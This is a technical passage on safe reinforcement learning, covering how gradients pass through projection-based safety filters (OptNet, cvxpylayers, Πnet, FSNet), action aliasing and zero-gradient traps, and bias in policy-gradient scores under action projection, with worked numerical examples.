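Some safe action sets have curved boundaries, such as the ellipse that limited the drone's acceleration in the previous section. Gros and colleagues derive the Jacobian for constraints of the general form $s_i(u) \le 0$. The first KKT condition is now

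$$\bar a - a + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla s_i(\bar a) = 0.$$

The difference from the linear case is that the normal $\nabla s_i$ turns as the executed action moves along the boundary. Differentiating therefore produces an extra term with the second derivatives of the constraints:

$$H\,d\bar a + \sum_i \nabla s_i\,d\lambda_i = da, \qquad H = I + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla^2 s_i(\bar a).$$

Let the columns of $N$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangential directions. The executed action has to stay on the boundary, so $d\bar a = Nn$ for some vector $n$. Multiplying the equation by $N^\top$ removes the terms in $d\lambda_i$, because the normals are perpendicular to every column of $N$. What remains is $N^\top H N\,n = N^\top da$, and hence

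$$M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top.$$

When the boundaries are flat, $H = I$ and the formula reduces to $M = NN^\top$, the same matrix as before. In the example, $N$ is the column $(0.8, -0.6)$, so $NN^\top$ has 0.64 and 0.36 on the diagonal and $-0.48$ in both off-diagonal positions.

The unit disc shows what curvature adds. Write the constraint as $s(u) = \tfrac12(\|u\|^2 - 1) \le 0$, so that $\nabla s = u$ and $\nabla^2 s = I$. A raw action at distance $r > 1$ from the centre projects to $\bar a = a/r$. The KKT condition gives $(1+\lambda)\bar a = a$, so $1 + \lambda = r$ and $H = rI$. With $t$ as the unit vector along the boundary,

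$$M = \frac{1}{r}\,t\,t^\top.$$

The normal direction disappears as it does at a flat boundary, and the tangential signal also shrinks by a factor of $r$.

The half-space $0.6\,u_1 + 0.8\,u_2 \le 1$ has a boundary that touches the disc at $(0.6, 0.8)$, and both filters map the raw action $(3, 4)$ to this point. If the raw action moves by 0.1 in the tangential direction, the executed action moves by 0.1 with the half-space but only 0.02 with the disc, because $r = 5$. The policy therefore learns about the tangential direction much more slowly with the disc.

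A designer might replace the disc with a many-sided polygon inside it, so that the projection remains a quadratic program. This changes how the tangential signal is lost but hardly changes how much is lost on average. At distance 5, only about one fifth of the raw actions project onto a face of the polygon and keep the full tangential signal, while the rest project to corners and lose all of it.

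Gros and colleagues extend their analysis to filters that plan ahead under uncertainty.

### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation requires $AA^\top$ and $N^\top H N$ to be invertible and the same constraints to stay active when the raw action changes slightly, but any of these conditions can fail.

The matrix $AA^\top$ has an inverse only if the normals of the active constraints are linearly independent. If a designer enters the same limit twice, every entry of $AA^\top$ in the example is 1, so it has no inverse. The projection is still smooth, and only the division of the correction between the two multipliers is ambiguous. Replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse gives the right Jacobian.

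Trouble with $N^\top H N$ is more serious, because it reflects a real ambiguity in the projection. Second-order sufficiency requires the distance to the raw action to increase to second order as the solution moves along the boundary. Convex constraints always meet this condition, since their curvature can only add to $H$, but an obstacle may violate it. Suppose the unsafe actions are exactly those inside the unit disc. The projection moves a raw action at distance $r < 1$ from the centre outwards to the circle, and the tangential factor is again $1/r$, which is now greater than one. At $r = 0.1$, the filter amplifies the tangential signal tenfold. At the centre, all points of the circle are equally close, so $N^\top H N$ is zero and the projection has no derivative.

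The remaining assumption is *strict complementarity*, which requires every active constraint to have a positive multiplier. It fails when a constraint holds with equality but does not change the action. The simplest case is a raw action exactly on the boundary. For the car that may accelerate at up to 0.14, the executed action is the smaller of the raw action and 0.14. Its slope is 1 below this limit, 0 above it, and undefined at the limit itself.

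The same happens beyond the boundary wherever the active set changes. In the example with two constraints, the raw action $(1.8, 1.15)$ projects to the corner, but the multiplier of the constraint $a_1 \le 1.2$ is zero. If the raw action moves slightly to one side, the executed action slides along the first boundary with the Jacobian calculated above, while on the other side it stays at the corner and the Jacobian is zero.

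Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) show in *Πnet* that projection onto any convex set is differentiable almost everywhere, because it never moves two points further apart and Rademacher's theorem applies to every function with this property. The raw actions where the projection is not differentiable form lines or surfaces with no volume. Gros and colleagues conclude that they can disregard the corresponding states.

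Neural networks already contain such kinks. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) points out that the ReLU, a standard building block that replaces negative numbers with zero, is itself a projection onto the non-negative numbers. A safety layer is therefore no less smooth than the network in front of it. The jump still affects training near the boundary, because one update can move the raw action across it and change which parts of the next gradient pass through the projection.

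### Software for the backward pass

If at most one constraint is active, as Dalal and colleagues assumed for their linear safety layer, the projection has a closed form that standard software can differentiate directly, giving the Jacobian derived above. For several constraints, the usual approach comes from *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017), whose layer solves a general quadratic program in the forward pass and a single linear system in the backward pass.

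For a projection with constraints $Gu \le h$, that system is

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & G^\top D(\lambda)\\ G & D(G\bar a - h)\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} d_u\\ d_\lambda\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} g\\ 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $D(\cdot)$ turns a vector into a diagonal matrix, $g$ is the critic's slope at the executed action, and the solution $d_u$ is the gradient with respect to the raw action. The software needs no separate list of active constraints, because an inactive constraint has $\lambda_i = 0$ and drops out of the first row, while an active one has zero slack, so the second row makes $d_u$ perpendicular to the constraint's normal. For $g = (1, 0.5)$ in the half-space example, the solution is $d_u = (0.4, -0.3)$, as before. The same solution yields the gradients with respect to $G$ and $h$, which matter when the filter is trained together with the policy.

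The backward pass adds almost no computation. OptNet uses an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the constraints and factorises a version of this matrix at every iteration. Amos and Kolter reuse the last factorisation to compute the gradient, which reduces the time for this step from cubic to quadratic in the problem's size.

OptNet (2017) also introduced a way to solve many quadratic programs at once on a GPU. In its test, a batch of 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints each took 0.18 seconds, against 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi on a CPU. The paper puts the practical limit at under 1,000 variables. Few machines have that many actuators, so the number of projections in a safety layer matters more than the size of each one.

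At a kink, the linear system has no unique solution. For the car with a raw action of exactly 0.14, both $\lambda$ and the slack are zero, and the two rows are $d_u = g$ and $d_u = 0$. The least-squares solution is $d_u = g/2$, halfway between the slopes on either side.

An interior-point solver also smooths the kink, because it stops when the product of the slack $\sigma$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ is small but not zero. The slope for the car is then $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$, which changes gradually from 1 to 0 across the boundary. If the solver stops at a product of $10^{-4}$, a raw action of 0.16 becomes 0.136 and the slope is about 0.15, whereas the exact values are 0.14 and 0. At a product of $10^{-8}$ the slope is practically zero. A loose solver tolerance can therefore let through some of the normal component that an exact projection would remove.

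OptNet requires the user to put the problem into a fixed matrix form. Agrawal and colleagues removed this step with *cvxpylayers*, which accepts a convex problem written much as it would appear on paper. A safety layer takes a few lines: the squared distance to the raw action, the constraints, and a statement of which quantities come from the network. The software then splits the calculation into three stages:

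- a linear map, plus a constant, turns the raw action and constraint coefficients into the data of a standard problem called a cone program;
- a solver finds the solution of the cone program;
- a second map of the same simple kind extracts the executed action from that solution.

The chain rule passes the gradient back through all three stages. The first and last stages only require multiplication by a fixed matrix, and implicit differentiation handles the middle one. The middle stage can use any solver for cone programs, because the derivative depends on the solution and not on the steps taken to reach it. To keep the first and last stages this simple, the software restricts how users may write the problem. For example, it rejects the product of two network outputs, though the user can usually rewrite such an expression with an additional variable.

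Where the linear system in the middle stage is singular, cvxpylayers returns a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues call a heuristic. At kinks, Walter and colleagues accept any element of the Clarke subdifferential, the set that contains the limits of nearby Jacobians and all their weighted averages. For the car, this set is every slope from 0 to 1, which includes the least-squares value of one half.

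In 2019, cvxpylayers on a CPU was about as fast as OptNet's solver on a GPU for dense problems with 128 variables, and roughly five times faster for large problems in which most coefficients were zero. Both are still slow for reinforcement learning. When Walter and colleagues used cvxpylayers to project the actions of a controller for a simulated pendulum, training for 10,000 steps took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as it did without the projection, depending on the algorithm.

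Markgraf and colleagues list computing derivatives as one drawback of putting the filter inside the policy. In the pendulum timings, though, finding the projection seems to take much longer than differentiating through it. Of the three algorithms, only SHAC differentiated through the filter, and it slowed by a factor of 5.1. PPO and SAC treated the filter as part of the environment and needed no derivative of it, yet they slowed by factors of 4.5 and 4.8. Each factor compares an algorithm with its own unfiltered version, so the gap between the factors is only a rough measure of the time the backward pass takes.

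### Faster layers

Πnet, the layer by Grontas and colleagues, speeds up both passes by exploiting the structure of projections. It replaces one difficult projection with many easy ones. For the half-space example, the layer would introduce an auxiliary variable $v$ and split the constraint into the equation $v = 0.6\,u_1 + 0.8\,u_2$ and the bound $v \le 1$. Projecting onto either set alone requires only a simple formula. Douglas–Rachford splitting alternates between these two projections, while pulling the result towards the raw action, until it converges to the true projection.

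At that point another iteration changes nothing. If $T$ denotes one iteration and $z$ its internal variables, then $z = T(z, a)$. Implicit differentiation applies to this equation just as it does to the KKT conditions:

$$\left(I - \frac{\partial T}{\partial z}\right)dz = \frac{\partial T}{\partial a}\,da.$$

Πnet solves the corresponding backward system approximately and iteratively, without constructing the matrix. Each step takes about as much computation as one step of the forward pass. Grontas and colleagues compared the resulting gradients with numerical estimates on two test problems, and the error fell rapidly as they allowed more backward steps. At kinks, they rely on stopping after a fixed number of steps as a heuristic. They outline how a generalised form of the derivative could justify the method there, but leave the full proof to future work.

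The timings below come from their benchmark of problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. They include a small neural network and the projection that follows it, but not the backward pass. JAXopt is another library that runs on a GPU and supports implicit differentiation.

| Layer | Hardware | One problem | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvxpylayers | CPU | 12.0 ms | 2,592 ms |
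| JAXopt | GPU | 13.4 ms | 137 ms |
| Πnet | CPU | 5.2 ms | 96 ms |
| Πnet | GPU | 6.5 ms | 13.5 ms |

For a single problem, Πnet is only about twice as fast as cvxpylayers. For a batch, it is 27 times faster on a CPU and nearly 200 times faster on a GPU. Πnet would therefore make little difference to a robot that runs one projection per control step, but it could greatly speed up a training run with a thousand parallel simulations. Training times, which do include the backward pass, show a similar gap. Twenty-five passes through the training data took 4 seconds with Πnet on a GPU and 28 seconds with Πnet on a CPU, compared with about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers. On problems ten times larger, training with JAXopt took roughly 14 hours.

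These benchmarks involve no reinforcement learning, and their problems have far more variables than most safety layers, so the gain for a robot with a few motors could be smaller. When Πnet stops after a limited number of iterations, its output satisfies the equations but may violate the inequalities slightly. In a safety layer, the inequalities are the safety constraints, so the designer has to allow enough iterations or add a margin.

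*FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) avoids projection. Its layer starts at the network's raw action and reduces the total squared constraint violation, for instance by gradient descent, until it reaches a feasible point. This minimization is unconstrained, so it takes less computation than projection, and the method also extends to non-convex sets. But implicit differentiation no longer works, because the raw action is only the starting point of the search and does not appear in the conditions that the final point satisfies. FSNet therefore has to unroll the search and differentiate through its steps.

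Unrolling introduces an error if the search stops early. In the half-space example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reduces the violation by a fifth at each step. After $K$ steps the Jacobian is

$$M_K = I - (1 - 0.8^K)\,w\,w^\top, \qquad w = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6\\ 0.8\end{bmatrix}.$$

After ten steps from $(2, 1)$, about 11 per cent of the normal component still gets through, and the action exceeds the limit by 0.11. After twenty steps, these figures fall to about 1 per cent and 0.01. Nguyen and Donti prove that this error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps under suitable smoothness conditions, so a moderate number of steps is enough.

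With one flat boundary, the search ends at the same point as the projection, but with several it generally doesn't. If the limit $u_1 \le 1.2$ also applies, a search from $(2, 1)$ in very small steps ends near $(1.14, 0.39)$ on the first boundary, while the nearest safe action is the corner $(1.2, 0.35)$. FSNet compensates during training by adding the squared distance between the network's output and the final point to the loss, which encourages small corrections. On convex test problems, its solutions came within 0.2 per cent of the optimum, and it ran orders of magnitude faster than conventional solvers. Those solvers solved the full optimisation problem from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show how FSNet would compare with a fast projection layer such as Πnet.

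## When does projection erase the learning signal?

The policy for the car that may accelerate at up to 0.14 ended up proposing 0.16. Its gradient in that state is zero because the filter also turns slightly larger or smaller raw actions into 0.14, so the return doesn't change. This is harmless if more throttle would earn a higher return, since 0.14 is then the best safe action. But the critic changes during training, and it may later assign a higher return to 0.05 because a slower approach makes it easier to stop at the charger. The policy should then reduce the throttle, but its gradient is still zero.

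### Many raw actions, one executed action

Markgraf and colleagues call the underlying cause *action aliasing*: the filter maps many raw actions to one executed action, so they all earn the same reward. For a convex safe action set, there is an exact description of the raw actions that share an executed action. Take a point $b$ on the boundary. The *normal cone* at $b$ contains every direction $n$ that leads away from the safe actions, in the sense that

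$$n^\top(u - b) \le 0 \quad\text{for every safe action } u.$$

Starting at $b$ and moving any distance in such a direction gives a raw action that projects back to $b$.

Where the boundary is flat or smoothly curved, the normal cone is a single ray along the outward normal. For the half-space $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 \le 1$, the ray from $(1.4, 0.2)$ passes through $(1.7, 0.6)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(4.4, 4.2)$. These raw actions need corrections of length 0.5, 1 and 5, but the machine executes $(1.4, 0.2)$ each time.

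At a corner, the cone widens into a wedge between the normals of the two boundaries. With the additional limit $a_1 \le 1.2$, the wedge at the corner $(1.2, 0.35)$ spans about 53 degrees. Every raw action in this wedge, including $(2, 1)$, $(3, 1)$ and all points between them, produces the same executed action.

### The same loss in the Jacobian and in the critic

If the gradient passes through the filter, aliasing appears as a loss of rank in the filter's Jacobian at unsafe raw actions. In their proof for zonotopes, Walter and colleagues show that the Jacobian is an orthogonal projector onto the directions in which the executed action can still move. The correction is nonzero and perpendicular to all of these directions, so they cannot span the action space, and the rank is at most $d-1$ for an action with $d$ components.

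To see what this does to learning, suppose that executing an action $u$ earns a return of

$$Q(u) = -\tfrac12\,\|u - u^*\|^2, \qquad u^* = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The best action $u^*$ is well inside the half-space, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. If the raw action is $(2, 1)$, the executed action is $(1.4, 0.2)$ and the critic's slope there is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, which points straight inward at $u^*$. With the Jacobian $M$ calculated earlier for this half-space, the policy receives

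$$M\begin{bmatrix}-0.6\\-0.8\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}-0.384+0.384\\ 0.288-0.288\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The executed action is a full unit away from the best one, and the gradient is exactly zero.

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named the *zero-gradient problem* in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. It occurs when the raw action is unsafe and no small change in the policy's parameters changes the executed action. They expected it to be particularly severe early in training, when an untrained network's raw actions are likely to lie far from the safe set.

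If the filter is part of the environment, the learning signal is lost in the critic instead. The action-value of a raw action is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two aliased raw actions lead to the same rewards and next states with the same probabilities, so they have the same action-value. An accurate critic therefore has no slope along the normal, which Markgraf and colleagues call a *flat-lining critic*. Aliased actions also have the same advantage, so the problem affects stochastic policies too.

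In the example, the raw actions on the line through $u^*$ and $(2, 1)$ are $u^* + t\,(0.6, 0.8)$. Up to $t = 1$, the filter leaves the action unchanged and the return is $-t^2/2$. For all larger $t$, the return is $-\tfrac12$. A policy that starts at $t = 0.9$ therefore reaches the best action, while one that starts at $t = 1.1$ stays where it is.

An accurate critic of raw actions equals $Q(s, \Phi(s,a))$, where $\Phi$ is the filter. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to $a$ is the Jacobian of the filter times the gradient of $Q$ at the executed action. Both placements therefore give a deterministic policy the same gradient when the critics are exact.

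The two differ when the critic is learned. The Jacobian depends only on the constraints, so its zero is exact regardless of the critic's quality. A learned critic only approximates the plateau in the return, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that its errors may alleviate the problem. Suppose the critic blurs the return by averaging it over half a unit on either side. At $t = 1.2$ the blurred return still rises towards the safe set, with a slope of about 0.26, so the policy moves inward and escapes the plateau. At $t = 2$, which is the raw action $(2, 1)$, the blurred return is as flat as the true one. A smooth critic thus helps mainly near the boundary. Other kinds of error can give the plateau a slope that pushes the raw action further from the safe set.

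### When the zero is right, and when it is a trap

Zero is the true gradient of the filtered objective, because no small change in the raw action changes the return. Whether it harms learning depends on the direction of the critic's gradient at the executed action.

Suppose the best action violates the constraint, lying at $(2, 1)$ instead of $(0.8, -0.6)$. At $(1.4, 0.2)$ the critic's slope is now $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points straight out of the safe set, and the Jacobian again cancels it completely. But this time $(1.4, 0.2)$ is the best safe action, because the return falls with the distance from $(2, 1)$ and no safe action is closer. The zero gradient therefore correctly leaves the policy where it is.

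The general rule follows from the KKT conditions. With flat boundaries, the gradient that reaches the policy is zero exactly when the critic's slope is a combination of the normals of the active constraints,

$$\nabla_{\bar a} Q = \sum_i \mu_i w_i.$$

The best safe action must also satisfy $\mu_i \ge 0$ for every $i$, which means that the return could rise only by breaking a constraint. Projection removes the combination whatever the signs of the $\mu_i$, so learning can get trapped at an action where some $\mu_i$ is negative. In the two versions of the example, $\mu$ is $-1$ when the best action lies inside the safe set and $+1$ when it lies outside. If the filter is part of the policy, training software could compute these numbers and detect the trap, but the gradient that reaches the policy does not contain them.

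A corner can also trap a policy when the better action lies along the boundary. Suppose the critic's slope at the corner $(1.2, 0.35)$ is $(0, 1)$, so only the second component matters. Then

$$(0, 1) = 1.25\,(0.6, 0.8) - 0.75\,(1, 0).$$

The negative multiplier belongs to the limit $a_1 \le 1.2$. The machine could reduce the first component and move along the other boundary to $(0.4, 0.95)$, which is safe and has a larger second component. The policy receives no learning signal toward that action because the Jacobian is zero at the corner.

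An obvious fix is to replace the Jacobian with the identity matrix, which restores the missing component by passing the critic's slope to the policy unchanged. This works in the trap, where the slope $(-0.6, -0.8)$ moves the raw action $(2, 1)$ back towards the safe set. But in the harmless case, it pushes the raw action further out at every update without changing the executed action. If the critic later assigns a higher value to an action inside the safe set, the policy must then move the raw action further to reach it.

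In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) tried this replacement on a four-legged robot that learned to navigate behind a CBF filter. In a simulated environment very different from the one used for training, the replacement lowered the success rate from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent. This drop reflects both how the robot learned and how well its behaviour transferred, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the outward drift. But it does show that ignoring the Jacobian can do far more damage than the zero gradient the replacement was meant to avoid.

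A trapped policy may still escape because its parameters affect many states at once. The car's policy $a = \theta d$ proposes 0.16 at distance 2 when $\theta = 0.08$. If a slower approach also increases the return at distance 3, where the filter is inactive, the gradient there lowers $\theta$. This reduces the raw action at distance 2 and can bring it back below 0.14, although the trapped state itself contributes no gradient. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the problem as wasted samples: if the gradient is zero in a large part of the state space, most of the agent's experience does nothing to improve the policy, and learning is slow.

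### How much of the gradient survives

The loss depends on how many components the action has and how many constraints are active. Suppose the critic's slope points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions. On average, each of $d$ perpendicular directions then carries an equal share of its squared length. With $k$ independent active constraints and flat boundaries, the average share that survives is therefore

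$$\frac{d-k}{d}.$$

A car with only a throttle has one action component ($d = 1$), so a single active constraint removes the whole learning signal. With two components, one active constraint leaves half the signal, and a corner, where two constraints are active, leaves none. For a robot with six motors, five sixths of the signal survives one active constraint and half survives three. Curved boundaries remove more. For an action at distance $r > 1$ from the centre of the unit disc, the surviving share is $1/(2r^2)$, or 2 per cent at a distance of 5.

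The practical evidence is clearest in the one-dimensional case. On a pendulum, two out of ten training runs failed with projection, compared with one without a filter. Walter and colleagues attribute the additional failure to the total loss of the gradient, although a difference of one run is weak evidence.

The number of active constraints also depends on how the designer writes them. The robot in Cinun and Hu's experiments measures distances along 120 directions and checks each at 20 future moments, which gives 2,400 safety conditions before counting any others. Keeping them as separate constraints in the projection could put the executed action at a corner. Their filter combines the conditions into one smooth function and projects onto a single half-space, so the projection removes only one of three dimensions. This makes the filter somewhat less permissive, because the smooth function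 is never larger than the smallest individual margin.

The policy can still reach the trap when a large share of the signal survives projection. In the first version of the example, the best action is $(0.8, -0.6)$. If the raw action starts at $(2.8, 0.4)$, the filter executes $(2.2, -0.4)$, where the critic's slope is $(-1.4, -0.2)$. The Jacobian turns this slope into $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which has half the squared length. Following this signal moves the policy parallel to the boundary and raises the return from $-1$ to $-0.5$. The raw action is then $(2, 1)$, and the critic's remaining slope is perpendicular to the boundary, so the Jacobian removes it and learning stops.

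The same happens in higher dimensions. The policy can use the tangential component of the gradient to improve along the boundary, but at the best point on the boundary only the normal component is left, and projection removes it. Extra dimensions make the improvement along the boundary more valuable, but they don't help the policy move inside the safe set.

### What experiments show

Markgraf and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and whose action consists of two thrusts. They fixed one state, computed its safe action set and trained a critic by supervised learning on random actions. Instead of training a policy network, they optimized the two raw thrusts directly with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the critic. The task was to balance at a safe equilibrium, and the best action lay inside the safe set.

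Without a filter, the 50 steps led to the best action. With the filter in the environment, the raw action settled outside the safe set, and its projection was not the best action. With the filter in the policy, the action made no progress in the normal direction and did not reach the best action. Both results match the half-space example.

In a repeat of the exercise, a point robot has to get around an obstacle to reach its goal. The best action for the task is unsafe, and the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. With the filter in the environment, the raw action settled outside the safe set, on the normal through the best safe action. This is the harmless case, because the filter would then execute the best safe action. With the filter in the policy, the action got stuck at a corner, where the second active constraint removed the tangential signal too.

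These pictures show the mechanism clearly but give little evidence of how often it occurs. Each covers only one state, so updates from other states can't move the raw action away from where it is stuck. In ordinary training, the critic is also still learning while the policy changes.

Lin and colleagues measured this loss of gradient during full training in 2021. In their bike-sharing task, an agent distributes 150 bikes over five stations, each of which holds up to 35. The agent learned with DDPG and a differentiable projection layer called OptLayer. The gradient was never zero at the executed action, after the layer, but it was close to zero at the raw action, before the layer, for most of the training, and the agent learned almost nothing. Only the layer separates the two measurements, so the projection caused the drop.

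The shape of the safe set probably contributed. In a smaller version with three stations, Lin and colleagues required the allocation to use every bike and respect every station's capacity. If the same rules apply to five stations, only 25 of the 175 places can stay empty. Using every bike always removes one of the five dimensions, and each full station removes another. With two full stations, two fifths of a random slope survive. At a corner, where four stations are full and the fifth holds 10 bikes, none of the slope survives.

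The experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, limited the total power of the motors. Projection onto this set can switch some motors off completely, and each motor switched off removes one more dimension from the gradient. The agent with the projection layer reached an average return of 1,399, against 6,513 for the paper's own Frank–Wolfe method, which avoids differentiating the projection. Part of this gap may come from fewer updates rather than lost gradient, because the projection layer was so slow that the policy behind it was updated only once every 50 steps. The bike-sharing task used the same update schedule, but there the gradient measurements directly support the paper's explanation that the gradient was lost.

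The layer did better on a two-jointed arm whose torques had to stay inside a disc, though its return of $-7.25$ was still below the Frank–Wolfe method's $-4.76$. Lin and colleagues attribute this to fewer unsafe raw actions in that task. A disc also has no corners, so projecting onto it always preserves some tangential signal.

None of these experiments tests how often a flat critic stops a full training run. Lin and colleagues included agents with the filter outside the policy, but their critics learned from executed actions. The policy update used the critics' slopes at raw actions outside the safe set, where the critics had no data, so the slopes were unreliable. This is a different problem from a critic that is accurate and flat.

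*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The agent learned to control a cart-pole system behind a CBF filter that used a learned model of the system's dynamics. The filter was part of the environment, and the critic learned from the policy's unfiltered actions. The learning algorithm, SAC, samples its actions randomly but still updates the policy using the critic's gradient with respect to the action, so learning can stop where that gradient is zero.

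Four of the ten runs never learned. Their returns stayed between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one of the four, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the entire action range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned.

Aliasing directly explains the critic's flatness over only 55 per cent of that range, but the critic was also flat over the rest, where different raw actions led to different executed ones. The paper suggests that when much of the range collapses early in training, the critic learns a value that doesn't depend on the action. An inaccurate critic can therefore extend the plateau as well as soften its edge. This qualifies Markgraf and colleagues' finding that aliasing does less harm when the filter is part of the environment. In the cart task, adding a penalty on the correction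 to the reward gave the critic a slope inside the aliased region, and all four stalled runs recovered.

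## Does projecting random actions bias the policy gradient?

When a deterministic policy's raw action lies outside the safe set, projection removes the part of its gradient perpendicular to the set's boundary. A stochastic policy can keep some of that part because some of the actions it samples fall inside the set. Suppose the action has one component with an upper limit of 1, and the policy samples raw actions from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. About 16 per cent of the samples fall below 1 and pass through unchanged. If the return equals the executed action, a small increase in the mean raises the expected return by about 0.16 times that increase, whereas a deterministic policy at 1.5 would have a gradient of zero.

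The sampled estimate of this gradient multiplies each draw's advantage by its score, which could be computed from either the raw action or the executed one. The estimate is right on average if the score uses the raw action. Using the executed action instead introduces a bias that more data doesn't remove.

### Probability piles up on the boundary

The remaining 84 per cent of the draws all become exactly 1. A probability density alone can't describe this, because under a density the probability of an interval shrinks to zero with its length, while every interval around 1, however short, contains at least 84 per cent of the executed actions. The executed action therefore has a density below 1 and a *point mass* at 1.

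With two action components, the probability collects along the edge of the safe set. Gros and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution projected onto a disc, which concentrates probability on the bounding circle. If the safe set is a polygon, each corner also receives a point mass, because a wedge of raw actions projects to it.

Markgraf and colleagues note that the distribution of executed actions has no closed form in general. They mention a variant that projects the mean, samples around it, and then projects the sample, but this doesn't remove the problem. If the boundary is flat and the projected mean lies exactly on it, half of the samples still fall outside the safe set and need the second projection.

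### Which action belongs in the score

For this policy, the score with respect to the mean is $(a - 1.5)/0.25$. The table compares three ways to compute it. The first uses the raw action for $a$, and the second uses the executed action. The third treats all draws beyond the limit as one event and uses the gradient of that event's log-probability.

| Raw action | Executed action | Score at raw action | Score at executed action | Score with boundary probability |
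|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −1.2 | −2 | +0.58 |
| 2.0 | 1 | +2 | −2 | +0.58 |
| Average over all draws | 0.96 | 0 | −2.17 | 0 |

The value 0.58 is the rate at which raising the mean moves probability across the limit, divided by the boundary probability of 0.841. That rate equals the raw density at the limit, about 0.484. The value is positive because a higher mean makes the executed action 1 more likely. The raw density's score at the executed action is negative because the density at exactly 1 falls as the mean moves away from it.

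A correct score must average to zero, because probabilities add up to one and some can rise only if others fall. If every action earned a return of 1, no change to the policy would help, and a correct estimator would leave the mean unchanged on average. The score at the executed action would instead push the mean down, with an average gradient of −2.17.

Using advantages instead of returns reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If the return equals the executed action, the true gradient is 0.16, and the wrong score with exact advantages gives 0.07. If the critic underestimates the state's value by 0.1, every advantage is 0.1 too high, and the wrong score gives −0.15, which moves the mean in the wrong direction. The same critic error doesn't change the expected value of either of the other two estimators, because their scores average to zero.

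*Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes clipping an action and then updating on the clipped value as off-policy, because the update applies the score of the raw-action distribution to data from the executed-action distribution.

### Why the raw score is unbiased

Gros and colleagues prove that the policy gradient behind a projection is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,\bar a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right], \qquad \bar a = \Phi(s,a).$$

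The score uses the raw action, while the advantage under the projected policy uses the executed action. This works because the filter's mapping from raw to executed actions doesn't depend on the policy parameters $\theta$. The parameters change only how often the policy proposes each raw action, so only the raw density needs differentiating.

The formal proof has to handle the missing density of the executed action. Gros and colleagues do this with an interior-point approximation, which adds a barrier to the projection:

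$$\bar a_\tau = \arg\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-a\|^2 - \tau\sum_i \log\big(-s_i(u)\big).$$

Here $s_i(u) \le 0$ are the safety constraints and $\tau$ is a small positive number. The barrier grows without limit near the boundary, so the result stays strictly inside the safe set. In the example with $\tau = 0.01$, the raw actions 1.5 and 2.0 become about 0.981 and 0.990, where the exact projection would map both to 1. Each executed action now comes from a single raw action, and the change-of-variables rule gives it an ordinary density:

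$$\pi_\tau(\bar a_\tau \mid s) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial a}{\partial \bar a_\tau}\right|.$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The determinant depends on the filter but not on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. The score of the smoothed action therefore equals the score of the raw one. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the smoothed filter approaches the exact projection and the formula above follows.

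The argument fails if the filter itself depends on the policy's parameters, because the determinant then has its own gradient. This matters for filters that plan ahead. Gros and colleagues allow the planning problem to include a cost for later steps, and their result holds as long as that cost doesn't depend on $\theta$. They used the estimator to train a policy behind such a filter on a simulated system with two state variables, but didn't report a run with the biased score for comparison.

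### The same mismatch in deterministic policies

A deterministic policy's update has no score term, but it can still mix up the raw and executed actions. Gros and colleagues show that the gradient is generally biased if it uses a critic of executed actions but omits the filter's Jacobian. In the earlier half-space example, the critic's slope at $(1.4, 0.2)$ was $(1, 0.5)$ and the correct signal was $(0.4, -0.3)$. Without the Jacobian, the policy receives $(1, 0.5)$ and raises the second component of its raw action when it should lower it.

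In a single state with a flat boundary, this extra signal would leave the executed action unchanged, but it also changes policy parameters used in other states. For the car's policy $a = \theta d$ with $\theta = 0.08$, suppose the critic's slope is 0.5 at distance 2, where the filter is active, and $-0.2$ at distance 3, where it is not. The correct contributions to the gradient are 0 and $3 \times (-0.2) = -0.6$, so $\theta$ should fall. Without the Jacobian, the first contribution becomes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the sum is $+0.4$, and $\theta$ rises.

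With a critic of raw actions, the update should leave the Jacobian out, since including it would count the filter's effect twice.

### Averaging out the noise

The score at the raw action is unbiased but noisier than it needs to be. In the table, the draws 1.2 and 2.0 have scores of −1.2 and +2, although the machine did the same thing both times. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, replace all scores beyond a limit with their average. For limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which may depend on the state, the new score is

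$$\tilde\psi(a) = \begin{cases} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \le \alpha) & \text{if } a \le \alpha,\\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) & \text{if } \alpha < a < \beta,\\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \ge \beta) & \text{if } a \ge \beta.\end{cases}$$

Fujita and Maeda prove that the gradient computed from the last column of the table has the same average as the gradient computed from the raw score, and never a higher variance. The variances are equal only if the raw score is constant beyond each limit, which is not true of the score for the mean of a normal distribution.

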